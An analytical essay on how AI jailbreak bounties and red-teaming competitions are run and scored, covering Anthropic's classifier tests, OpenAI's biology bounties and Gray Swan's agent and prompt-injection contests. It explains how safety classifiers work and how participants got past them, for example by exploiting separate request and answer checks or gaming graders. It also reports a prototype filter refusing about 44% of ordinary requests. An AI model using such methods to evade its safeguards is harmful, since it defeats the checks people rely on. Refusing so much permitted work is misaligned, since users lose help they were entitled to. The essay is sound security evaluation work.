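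Hunters have to demonstrate the attack, and to be sure of payment they have to do so on a fully updated version. The company pays nothing for the output of automated scanners, for flaws its own staff have already identified from public sources, or for duplicates. If the organisers don't record duplicates either, they lose evidence of how many easy bypasses remain, because frequent rediscovery of the same ones suggests that few are left. The rules forbid hunters to publish a finding until the company has released a fix and the flaw has an official identifier, so outsiders may never learn how many bypasses the programme has found.

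Wordfence, which makes a firewall for sites that run on the publishing software WordPress, also runs a bounty with rewards of up to $31,200. The bounty pays for flaws in WordPress plugins and themes. It excludes bypasses of firewall rules, listing them among issues that Wordfence considers to have minimal impact on a site's security or to be unlikely to lead to real attacks. This fits the idea that a bypass is harmless unless the site behind the firewall has a flaw. But the bounty's payouts, or a lack of them, don't measure how well a firewall resists evasion.

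Wordfence also limits how many unassessed reports a hunter can have at one time, from 10 for newcomers to 50 for those with the best record. A similar limit might have left the Core Rule Set's volunteers less exhausted. It would also have reduced the number of reports they received in three weeks, without making the rules any harder to bypass.

On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) opened a public challenge as part of its bounty programme. Researchers try to get past Cloudflare's firewall and capture a flag, as in Vercel's programme.

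## What happened when people were paid to defeat Anthropic's classifiers?

Vercel paid for every distinct way past its firewall, but Anthropic has offered its highest rewards for a rarer kind of bypass called a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets an AI model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's 2024 bounty turned up many partial bypasses but no universal jailbreak. In February 2025, participants in a public challenge found one within a week.

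### How the classifiers work

To build its classifiers, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests writes example requests and answers for each kind. Programs then translate the examples, paraphrase them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. To limit false positives, Anthropic adds harmless requests from outside contractors. It then trains language models on all these examples to act as classifiers.

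The first generation had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, the other estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the answer was cut off.

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need correct help with nearly all of them. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are no longer independent, because the same strategy works on nearly every step. Anthropic used a similar model, which it calls illustrative, and took the 60% from its most successful bounty participant. A real attacker could also fill some of the gaps from textbooks.

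### Two months without a universal jailbreak

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications to attack an unreleased system, with rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic partnered with HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew the system's general design and had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

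Anthropic estimated how many hours participants spent from usage logs, calibrated against the hours they reported. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's announcements reflects the low end of that interval, though Anthropic warns that self-reported hours may have inflated all of these figures.

To judge an answer, Anthropic first put each question to a model without safeguards, and a language model listed the key points in the replies. A grading model then scored each jailbroken answer by how many of those points it contained. The answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

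Participants submitted 113 reports. How well they did depends on the standard:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| One report answers all ten questions, at half the detail | no reports |
| One report answers more than six questions, at half the detail | nine reports |
| One report answers more than five questions, at full detail | no reports |
| All of one person's reports combined, at full detail | six questions at most |

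Anthropic paid participants more for answering more questions. It paid a total of $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about their hours. Participants clearly got some harmful information out of the model, but nobody found a single strategy that worked on all ten questions.

The choice of questions probably mattered a lot. Attacks succeeded on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four. A universal jailbreak had to work on all ten, so the same attacks might have included one if the questions had been easier.

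The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is close to the worst false positive rates in Check Point's firewall benchmark. Anthropic says it put robustness first and accepted the refusals. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so much, so the null result is little evidence of how a usable system would have done.

One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a bug in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic attributed the success to this bug and didn't count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but an attacker would have benefited whichever part had failed.

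### From 86% to 4.4%

Anthropic then built a usable version by writing a longer list of permitted content, adjusting the thresholds and training the classifiers from a smaller, cheaper model. The revised classifiers covered only chemical weapons. In the test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, they cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

In the paper, Anthropic reports this result for a held-out set of 5,681 prompts, built with methods that it hadn't used to vary the training examples. The headline percentages may therefore be based on fewer than 10,000 prompts, but either number is large enough for the fall to be real. Anthropic also chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximize the detection rate on its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. That may make the result look slightly better than it should, though the effect is probably small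 because there were only two thresholds to choose.

The 86% success rate against Claude without classifiers comes from a set that contained only working attacks, because Anthropic had thrown out every prompt that failed on a model without safeguards. When Anthropic replayed a sample of prompts written by people in the prototype bounty, Claude gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them without classifiers and 0.5% with both of the prototype's classifiers switched on. Even a model with no training in refusal gave a harmful answer to only about 16%. Anthropic suspects that participants had often changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. The difference between 86% and 14% is therefore mostly due to how the testers assembled the prompts.

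With the revised system, the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, where a classifier against chemical weapons has the most opportunities to make mistakes. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

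At a success rate of 4.4%, about 440 of every 10,000 prompts still work. No single method of altering a prompt got answers to all ten test questions, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the system would also resist universal jailbreaks. But the prompts came from a fixed list, and nobody tried to improve the ones that had nearly worked.

### Five days, then four winners

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told participants whether they had passed. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out people who tried but never passed a level.

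Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did on the sixth and seventh. If the challenge had ended on the Friday, Anthropic could have reported a second null result, based on hundreds of participants.

Anthropic had announced prizes only on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Two different entrants won these prizes, and Anthropic then added prizes for the other two who passed all eight levels, bringing the total to $55,000. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one of the four used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The borderline strategy needed substantial changes for some questions, and the participant had to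 supply parts of the answer to the last question.

The difference between one jailbreak and several may not matter much to someone who wants the information, since all four got detailed answers to all eight questions. It matters more when jailbreaks are passed on, because a person with no skill in finding new ones can use a universal jailbreak, while narrow ones have to be matched to the questions and a new question may need another.

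### Why the two results are compatible

It is tempting to read the two tests as a claim and its refutation, but they differed in almost everything that affects the outcome.

| | Prototype bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| Duration | two months | one week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | ten, on four kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
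| Feedback | one retry after grading | automatic grader, open to repeated use |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one |

The biggest difference is probably in the classifiers. The prototype blocked almost half of all requests, and it is far harder to disguise an attack as a harmless request when harmless requests are also blocked. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the system in the challenge, but it built the demonstration to resemble real use, and the revised classifiers against chemical weapons refused very few requests.

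The grader also helped attackers, because they could check at once whether an answer was good enough and so knew which changes to keep. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test the answer by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same system. In normal operation, it could have retrained the classifiers and investigated users who kept triggering them.

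The participants were also different people. For the Core Rule Set, changing the participants had been enough to raise the number of reports from zero to 175. Even an identical repeat of the first test might have ended differently, because failing to find a jailbreak in a given number of hours is weak evidence that none exists.

### What the invited programmes found in 2025

Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty in May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran until 18 May, and on 22 May the participants moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4.

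Anthropic published the results in January 2026, in its paper on the next generation of classifiers. It compares four systems that people had attacked for rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Anthropic doesn't say which programme produced each set of results, but the oldest system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model used in the May bounty.

All four campaigns used eight questions. Anthropic calls an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

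| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk flaws | Per 1,000 queries | Flaws that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier for both sides | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | none |
| Production version | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | none |

Anthropic's first-generation classifiers did worse than their publicity suggested. The announcement *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty on them "in which one universal jailbreak was found". The accompanying paper reports four that got every question answered at half detail, and their finders needed an average of 27 hours each. Participants exploited the fact that the two classifiers checked requests and answers separately.

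The newer systems evaluate each answer together with the request that prompted it. In the production version, a detector called a probe uses very little computation to monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and their combined scores determine whether the answer continues. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original.

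Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk flaw. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work. Both are valid measures of effort, but the total includes time spent by people who failed, so a company that quotes only the total makes its filter sound many times harder to beat.

Anthropic prefers flaws per query as its main measure because the campaigns differed so much in size. It excludes participants whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since some had been using the free access for other things. The rate still depends on how people work, because a participant who uses a script to send thousands of slight variations lowers it without making the filter any stronger. The production campaign averaged 114 queries an hour. The counts are also small. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced fewer than two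 flaws, so finding only one is hardly evidence of an improvement.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two campaigns. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. But it also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to report a flaw that worked on six of the eight. That could have lowered the count of high-risk flaws. I trust the fall from 13 flaws to a handful more than the ranking of the three newer systems.

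The bounty on the two-stage system drew 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Since the jailbreaks existed, the null result for this system, at least, reflected the limits of the people and methods in the bounty.

### How far refusals fell

Anthropic announced a refusal rate of 0.05% for the production version, "an 87% drop" from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38 in the first paper, which was a percentage-point increase measured on 5,000 conversations. In the second paper, the other systems' refusal rates on real traffic were 0.073% for the last generation, 0.038% for the single classifier and 0.036% for the two-stage system.

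The production version's refusal rate is about a third lower than the last generation's, though slightly higher than that of the two systems before it. These differences would affect few users. Even a rate of 0.073% means about seven refusals in 10,000 queries, compared with 4,400 for the prototype.

The figures also come from different models and periods. Anthropic measured the production version in a month-long trial on real traffic, and the others in their first week of use. The rates count every request the classifiers flagged, including any flagged correctly, so they are best read as an upper limit on false positives.

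Before the attacks began, Anthropic set most of these classifiers to flag about 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. This made them easier to compare with one another than firewalls tested at their default settings.

### When is an answer harmful enough to count?

All these results depend on a grader that compares answers with those of an unguarded model. If the unguarded model averages ten points on a question, a jailbroken answer with six points would pass at a threshold of half. It would fail at 75%, the threshold Anthropic later used for a "strong pass", which earned participants a small bonus.

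The tests set different thresholds for success, so a success in one might have been a failure in another. The prototype bounty paid for answers with at least half the detail. The automated test was stricter on the defender because an answer needed to cover only 25% of the topics, though at least two of those had to be harmful and the grader had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. In the public challenge, a model checked whether an answer shared enough details with the unguarded model's answer.

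The number of questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal has also changed. In the first paper, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, but tested for all ten. In the second, Anthropic defines it as one that works on a majority, and reports that none worked on all eight. But the one high-risk flaw in the production version produced answers to at least six of the eight at half detail. Six is a majority, so by the second paper's definition there was arguably one universal jailbreak.

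Nine reports from the prototype test contained answers to at least seven of ten questions at half detail, which is also a majority. By the later definition, those nine were arguably universal jailbreaks, although the test is Anthropic's best-known example of finding none.

Points are also a rough measure of danger. The graders checked whether an answer resembled the unguarded model's, so an answer that repeated that model's mistakes would score well, and one containing the one detail an attacker lacked might score badly. Anthropic found that the most successful participants in the prototype bounty had mostly exploited the grading. Some asked for something less harmful than the set question, and others collected points with very long answers. Anthropic believes that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. If so, the half-detail results overstate how much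 useful information the participants got.

Anthropic measured this loss directly for two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the previous generation. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. By the jailbreak tax formula, these are losses of 56% and 34%. Anthropic concludes that because the loss varies, attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

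In the public challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% at the fourth level, apparently because it was a model trained to avoid such material. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if it had run the grader again. Because only four people completed the challenge, even one wrong verdict could have changed the outcome. Anthropic rechecked the results of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

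### Fable 5 and the bypass that stopped a release

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills, behind classifiers meant to block most uses of those skills. According to SecurityWeek, more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bounty had turned up no universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone until the end of the month.

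The cause was a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them found the same flaws, and all of them could write the demonstration code.

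Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and it says the Amazon method reached a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. If that is right, the researchers got past the filter without obtaining the kind of harmful help it is meant to prevent. That may not count as a bypass at all under the definition used for firewalls, which requires the input to be harmful. But a government that hears "the safeguards failed" has no simple way to tell whether the researchers obtained anything harmful.

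Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Like a regression test, the 99% figure covers only a known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI models, counts jailbreaks differently and says it already had 11 for Fable 5. It tries every technique that has worked on any model and counts those that still work, whether or not they are universal. Both companies have a commercial interest in the count, since 0DIN benefits if it is high and Anthropic if it is low. SecurityWeek reported that when another researcher publicly claimed a jailbreak, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but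 it was assessing its own filter.

An outside comparison supports Anthropic's broader claim that the classifiers are hard to beat. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI had previously tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

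False positives had increased since January. Requests that the classifiers flag now go to the older Opus 4.8, which happened in up to 5% of early Fable 5 sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries for the earlier classifiers. A session can contain many queries and the new classifiers also cover hacking, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits Anthropic's statement that it had made the safety margin much larger. On tests of hacking skill, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with the classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8. This shows that the classifiers catch ordinary, undisguised requests, which is much easier than stopping a jailbreak.

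### A scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak gets points for four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can get hold of it

The points add up to a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, it gets a 0 and the scoring stops.

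Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw just before it became public would have been severe. Today the same output would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Scoring jailbreaks this way is a sensible way to measure danger, but it makes the scores a poor measure of a filter. As other tools improve, the number of severe jailbreaks can fall even if the classifiers let through as much as before. When a company puts the same classifiers in front of a more capable model, an old bypass can become more severe. Comparing filters over time would also require a count of bypasses that ignores what other tools can do.

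By November the idea had spread to the wider industry. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. The proposal resembles the system security researchers already use for software flaws.

The scale has also changed what Anthropic reports. For Fable 5, it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For the later Fable 5.1, it says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means the top level of the draft scale, the new statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks one level down, which might include a universal jailbreak that was hard to find and use. Comparing the two statements therefore can't show whether the safeguards improved. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch,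 but more than those of Opus 5, another current model.

### Exchanges that no classifier checked

The bounties could not have found exchanges that Anthropic's classifiers failed to cover, because the participants all attacked systems in which Anthropic had made sure that the classifiers were running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an 11-month gap in which its classifiers against biological weapons didn't cover exchanges with contractors. Nothing suggests that a contractor misused the model.

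## What do other AI bounties and red-teaming competitions make public?

Anthropic has published participant numbers, hours and grading rules, even for tests that its classifiers failed, so outsiders can dispute its results. OpenAI has offered bounties with a similar aim, but it requires all participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Gray Swan, which tests models for AI developers, publishes far more. It runs open red-teaming competitions, in which members of the public attack AI systems with the makers' permission. People outside these programmes also find jailbreaks.

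### OpenAI's biology bounties

The series began with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) came in April. In July, OpenAI (2026) made that bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 | From July 2026 |
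|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex Desktop app | GPT-5.6 and later models (GPT-5.5 until 27 July) |
| Questions | ten, biology and chemistry | ten, biology and chemistry | five, biology | number not announced |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | $25,000, first finder only | $25,000, first finder only | $25,000, first finder only | $50,000 |
| Reward for answering every question with several jailbreaks | $10,000, first team only | $10,000, first team only | at OpenAI's discretion | at OpenAI's discretion |
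| Access | by application or invitation | by application or invitation | by application or invitation | by application |
| Non-disclosure agreement | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the first three bounties, a participant had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer every question from a "clean chat", with no earlier conversation. That is stricter than Anthropic's tests, in which participants could adapt a strategy slightly to each question. Under Anthropic's latest definition, a universal jailbreak also only has to work on a majority of the questions. In OpenAI's first two bounties, a prompt that worked on nine questions out of ten would have earned a discretionary award at most.

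The GPT-5 bounty added the condition that the prompt must work "without prompting moderation", which presumably means without triggering OpenAI's misuse detection systems. A jailbreak that got all ten answers but was detected would then not count. An attacker who already had the answers might not mind being detected, so if no entry succeeded under this rule, it would still be unclear whether someone could get the information and lose only their account.

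Cutting the number of questions from ten to five made the prize easier to win. If each question has an independent 60% chance of being answered, as in Anthropic's illustration, the chance of getting every answer rises from 0.6% with ten questions to about 8% with five. The April bounty also covered only one app, so even a published result might not have applied to ChatGPT. Because of these changes, a success in one round and a failure in another would reveal little about whether the safeguards had improved.

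OpenAI reports no outcome in any of the four announcements. It published the latest almost ten months after testing began in the GPT-5 bounty, but didn't mention how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. The announcements are invitations, so OpenAI may have reported results elsewhere, but none of the four refers to any.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

For the first three bounties, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". There is a good case for keeping the prompts secret, because others could copy a universal jailbreak while the developer was still retraining its safeguards. The model's answers could also be dangerous, and even the list of questions would help someone work out which steps OpenAI considers most sensitive.

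The case for keeping the outcome secret is much weaker. A developer could publish, as Anthropic has, the number of participants, their hours and the most questions anyone got answered, without revealing how they did it. The agreement restricts what participants can disclose, but nothing in the announcements prevents OpenAI from publishing totals. A developer may have reason to wait until a successful jailbreak is fixed, because news of it could encourage others to look for it, but that hardly justifies never publishing.

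Without totals, outsiders can't tell a null result from a success that OpenAI did not disclose, or from a bounty that hardly anyone attempted. The right conclusion to draw from silence depends on the developer's usual practice. If a developer never publishes outcomes, silence is equally likely after a success and after a null result, so it isn't evidence for either.

Suppose instead that developers publish 80% of null results but only 20% of successful jailbreaks. These percentages are invented, but developers could plausibly prefer to publish good news. If 50 of 100 bounties ended in a successful jailbreak, 40 of those successes and 10 null results would go unpublished, so a bounty with no published outcome would have an 80% chance of having ended in a jailbreak. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which pattern fits the company, so the lack of a published result shouldn't count as evidence that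 its safeguards held.

Secrecy can also keep companies from learning about a jailbreak that works on their models as well as a competitor's. OpenAI's terms, read literally, prevent a participant from warning Anthropic or Google about such a prompt. OpenAI could warn them itself, but its announcements don't commit it to doing so. The announcements also give no end date for the duty of confidentiality, whereas Positive Technologies eventually lets participants in its firewall bounty publish.

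### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan holds its competitions on a public website called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by staff from Gray Swan and AISI, describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it.

The participants attacked agents, which are AI models that can act through tools such as a database or a payment system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 22 models in 44 scenarios, each with its own rules and a forbidden goal. In one scenario, participants had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records, and in another, to get a sales agent to charge far more for insulin than the law allowed. The tools were simulated.

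Participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking, but they saw its replies immediately and could try again. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts were available to settle appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model.

A later Gray Swan competition covered only indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives the results of the competition's two main waves.

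| | Agent competition, 2025 | Indirect injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | four weeks | two weeks |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Scenarios or target behaviours | 44 | 37 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the 2025 competition, participants repeatedly got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario it faced. This is the firmest result because it doesn't depend on how attempts are counted.

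The success rates depend on what counts as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7% for the 2025 competition, almost four times the 3.4% in the table. It divides successes by user sessions, and a session presumably contained several attempts. The later paper counts "chats", in which a participant tries an attack and sees the reply, separately from "submissions", in which the participant then asks for a verdict. Its 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the chats and 12.8% of the submissions. All these percentages can be correct, but a developer who wants a model to look safe will prefer to quote the lower ones.

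About seven in eight submissions failed, even though participants had seen the agent's reply before asking for a verdict. They may have submitted doubtful cases in case they passed, or mistakenly believed their attacks had worked. Either way, a claimed jailbreak is much weaker evidence if only its finder has judged it.

The two rates in the last row of the table cover different mixes of attacks, so they don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. In 2025, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The later competition tested only indirect injections, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. If sessions and submissions are roughly comparable, the success rate for indirect injections fell by about half. The models, scenarios and participants also changed, so better defences are only one possible reason.

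### How a competition differs from a bounty on one system

In a bounty on one guarded system, everyone works on the same problem. The 2025 competition instead offered 968 combinations of model and scenario and rewarded participants for their total number of successes. Participants who wanted to climb the leaderboard had an incentive to find easy combinations and keep collecting successes there. The total of 62,000 successes is therefore weak evidence of how long the best-defended agent would have withstood a determined attacker.

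The count of 8,648 also includes many near-copies. The later competition removed an attack only if it was identical to another one aimed at the same model and behaviour, so a version with one word changed counted again. The figure is not a count of separate weaknesses, and neither is the 511 payloads from the Core Rule Set's bounty.

Competitions are better than bounties for comparing models because participants attack all the models under the same rules. In 2025, attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's models. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had weeks of practice, so the success rate of attacks against it may be too high. The later competition effectively randomized which model each participant was offered first, which reduces the advantage of a model that people happen to attack last.

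These rates describe whole agents, so they don't show whether a separate classifier was running or how much it contributed to the result. They also don't count false positives, so an agent that refused every task would rank first.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also uses "universal" in a weaker sense, for groups of closely similar attacks that worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. One of its examples succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on two other companies' models. It would not have won OpenAI's top prize, which required success on every question.

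The organisers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks. After a stricter automated check, they took up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. If all 22 models contributed, the maximum was 4,840 (22 models × 44 scenarios × 5 attacks), so at least 828 of the 968 combinations must have supplied all five. Successes therefore weren't confined to a few weak models, even if participants concentrated on the easier ones.

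The benchmark was run on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on some model, so someone starting from nothing would need many more attempts. But the two new models failed too, and attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on weaker ones, so anyone who obtains a collection like this can skip much of the work of finding attacks.

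That creates a conflict between openness and safety, which OpenAI avoids by publishing nothing. The organisers planned to release test cases but keep the leaderboard private, so developers couldn't tune their models to it and attackers couldn't misuse it. Their paper includes shortened examples of successful attacks. The scenarios were artificial, so the stakes are lower than for biological weapons, but the same strategies might work on real agents.

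### The Arena's relaunch

Gray Swan redesigned the Arena in October 2026 and opened it with a three-week contest in indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the $300,000 in prize money. Gray Swan called it its largest competition so far and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. It appears not to have published the results yet.

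*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's account of its own model, calls the contest a public bug bounty against "production agent harnesses", the software that companies ship with their models so the models can use tools. That should make the results more relevant to real products than the 2025 results were. Gray Swan had already held at least six rounds of a similar competition between late 2025 and August 2026, with scenarios as difficult as the coding and computer tasks that leading models can now do. Regular rounds could show whether agents are improving, if enough scenarios and participants stay the same.

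The participants will probably change. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk. In the first competition, in September 2024, the targets were chatbots, and the best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Participants jailbroke some models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Attacking an agent now takes much more technical skill.

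About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but the indirect injection competition had only 464 participants. If skilled attackers leave, success rates will fall even when the agents are no safer. Gray Swan offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to prevent this.

The public Arena also shows only part of what Gray Swan tests, even though Gray Swan is the most open organiser in this field. Every model there has its safeguards on, according to Fredrikson. The company runs separate private arenas for AI developers, sometimes with unguarded models, and the vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Developers pay for both kinds of arena and can choose which systems the public gets to attack.

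### Jailbreaks reported outside any programme

People who find a jailbreak on their own can report it to the developer or to a body that coordinates reports of security flaws, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services without any change in wording. It listed eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as affected by one of the jailbreaks, which its finder had named "Inception". OpenAI's bounties don't issue public warnings like this.

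A dispute over that jailbreak became public in December 2026. According to an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported these to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's IPO, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. He complains that Anthropic didn't answer his emails.

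The researcher is almost certainly David Kuszmar, because the Greek article links to an article he published in July. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026) describes exploits that worked on nearly all major models, and calls for slower deployment and more transparency. Anthropic appears not to have responded publicly to the December complaint, so the account of the unanswered emails comes only from Kuszmar.

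Both sides could be honest about whether the jailbreak worked, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a repair cuts a jailbreak's success rate to one in ten, a company that retries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no success and closing the report. A researcher who kept trying would still get it to work. Anthropic has also replaced its models several times since the CERT/CC note, and a fix for one model may not work on the next. The Core Rule Set's maintainers were similarly surprised when they reran the payloads from reports they had closed.

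According to the Greek article, Kuszmar argues that even the crudest blocklist should have caught prompts that Anthropic already had. If the facts are as he describes them, his complaint about how the company handled his report is fair. But a blocklist would be a poor fix, because an attacker could reword the prompts.

Claude's answers also help show whether the December prompts bypassed a classifier. Kuszmar's seven jailbreaks drew out information on subjects including petrol bombs, illegal drugs and uranium enrichment. Anthropic has tested its classifiers mainly on weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and relies on the model's training to refuse many other requests. If the December prompts produced only a recipe for a petrol bomb, they showed that this training failed, but not necessarily that a classifier was bypassed.

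An outside expert can help in such disputes by examining the evidence. Anthropic showed Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, the report that led it to withdraw Fable 5 in June. In an Atlantic passage that Willison (2026) quotes, she describes what happened as "the model working as intended" for defensive work, which supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. She said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, but Anthropic had chosen her, and readers who can't see the report have to rely on her judgement.

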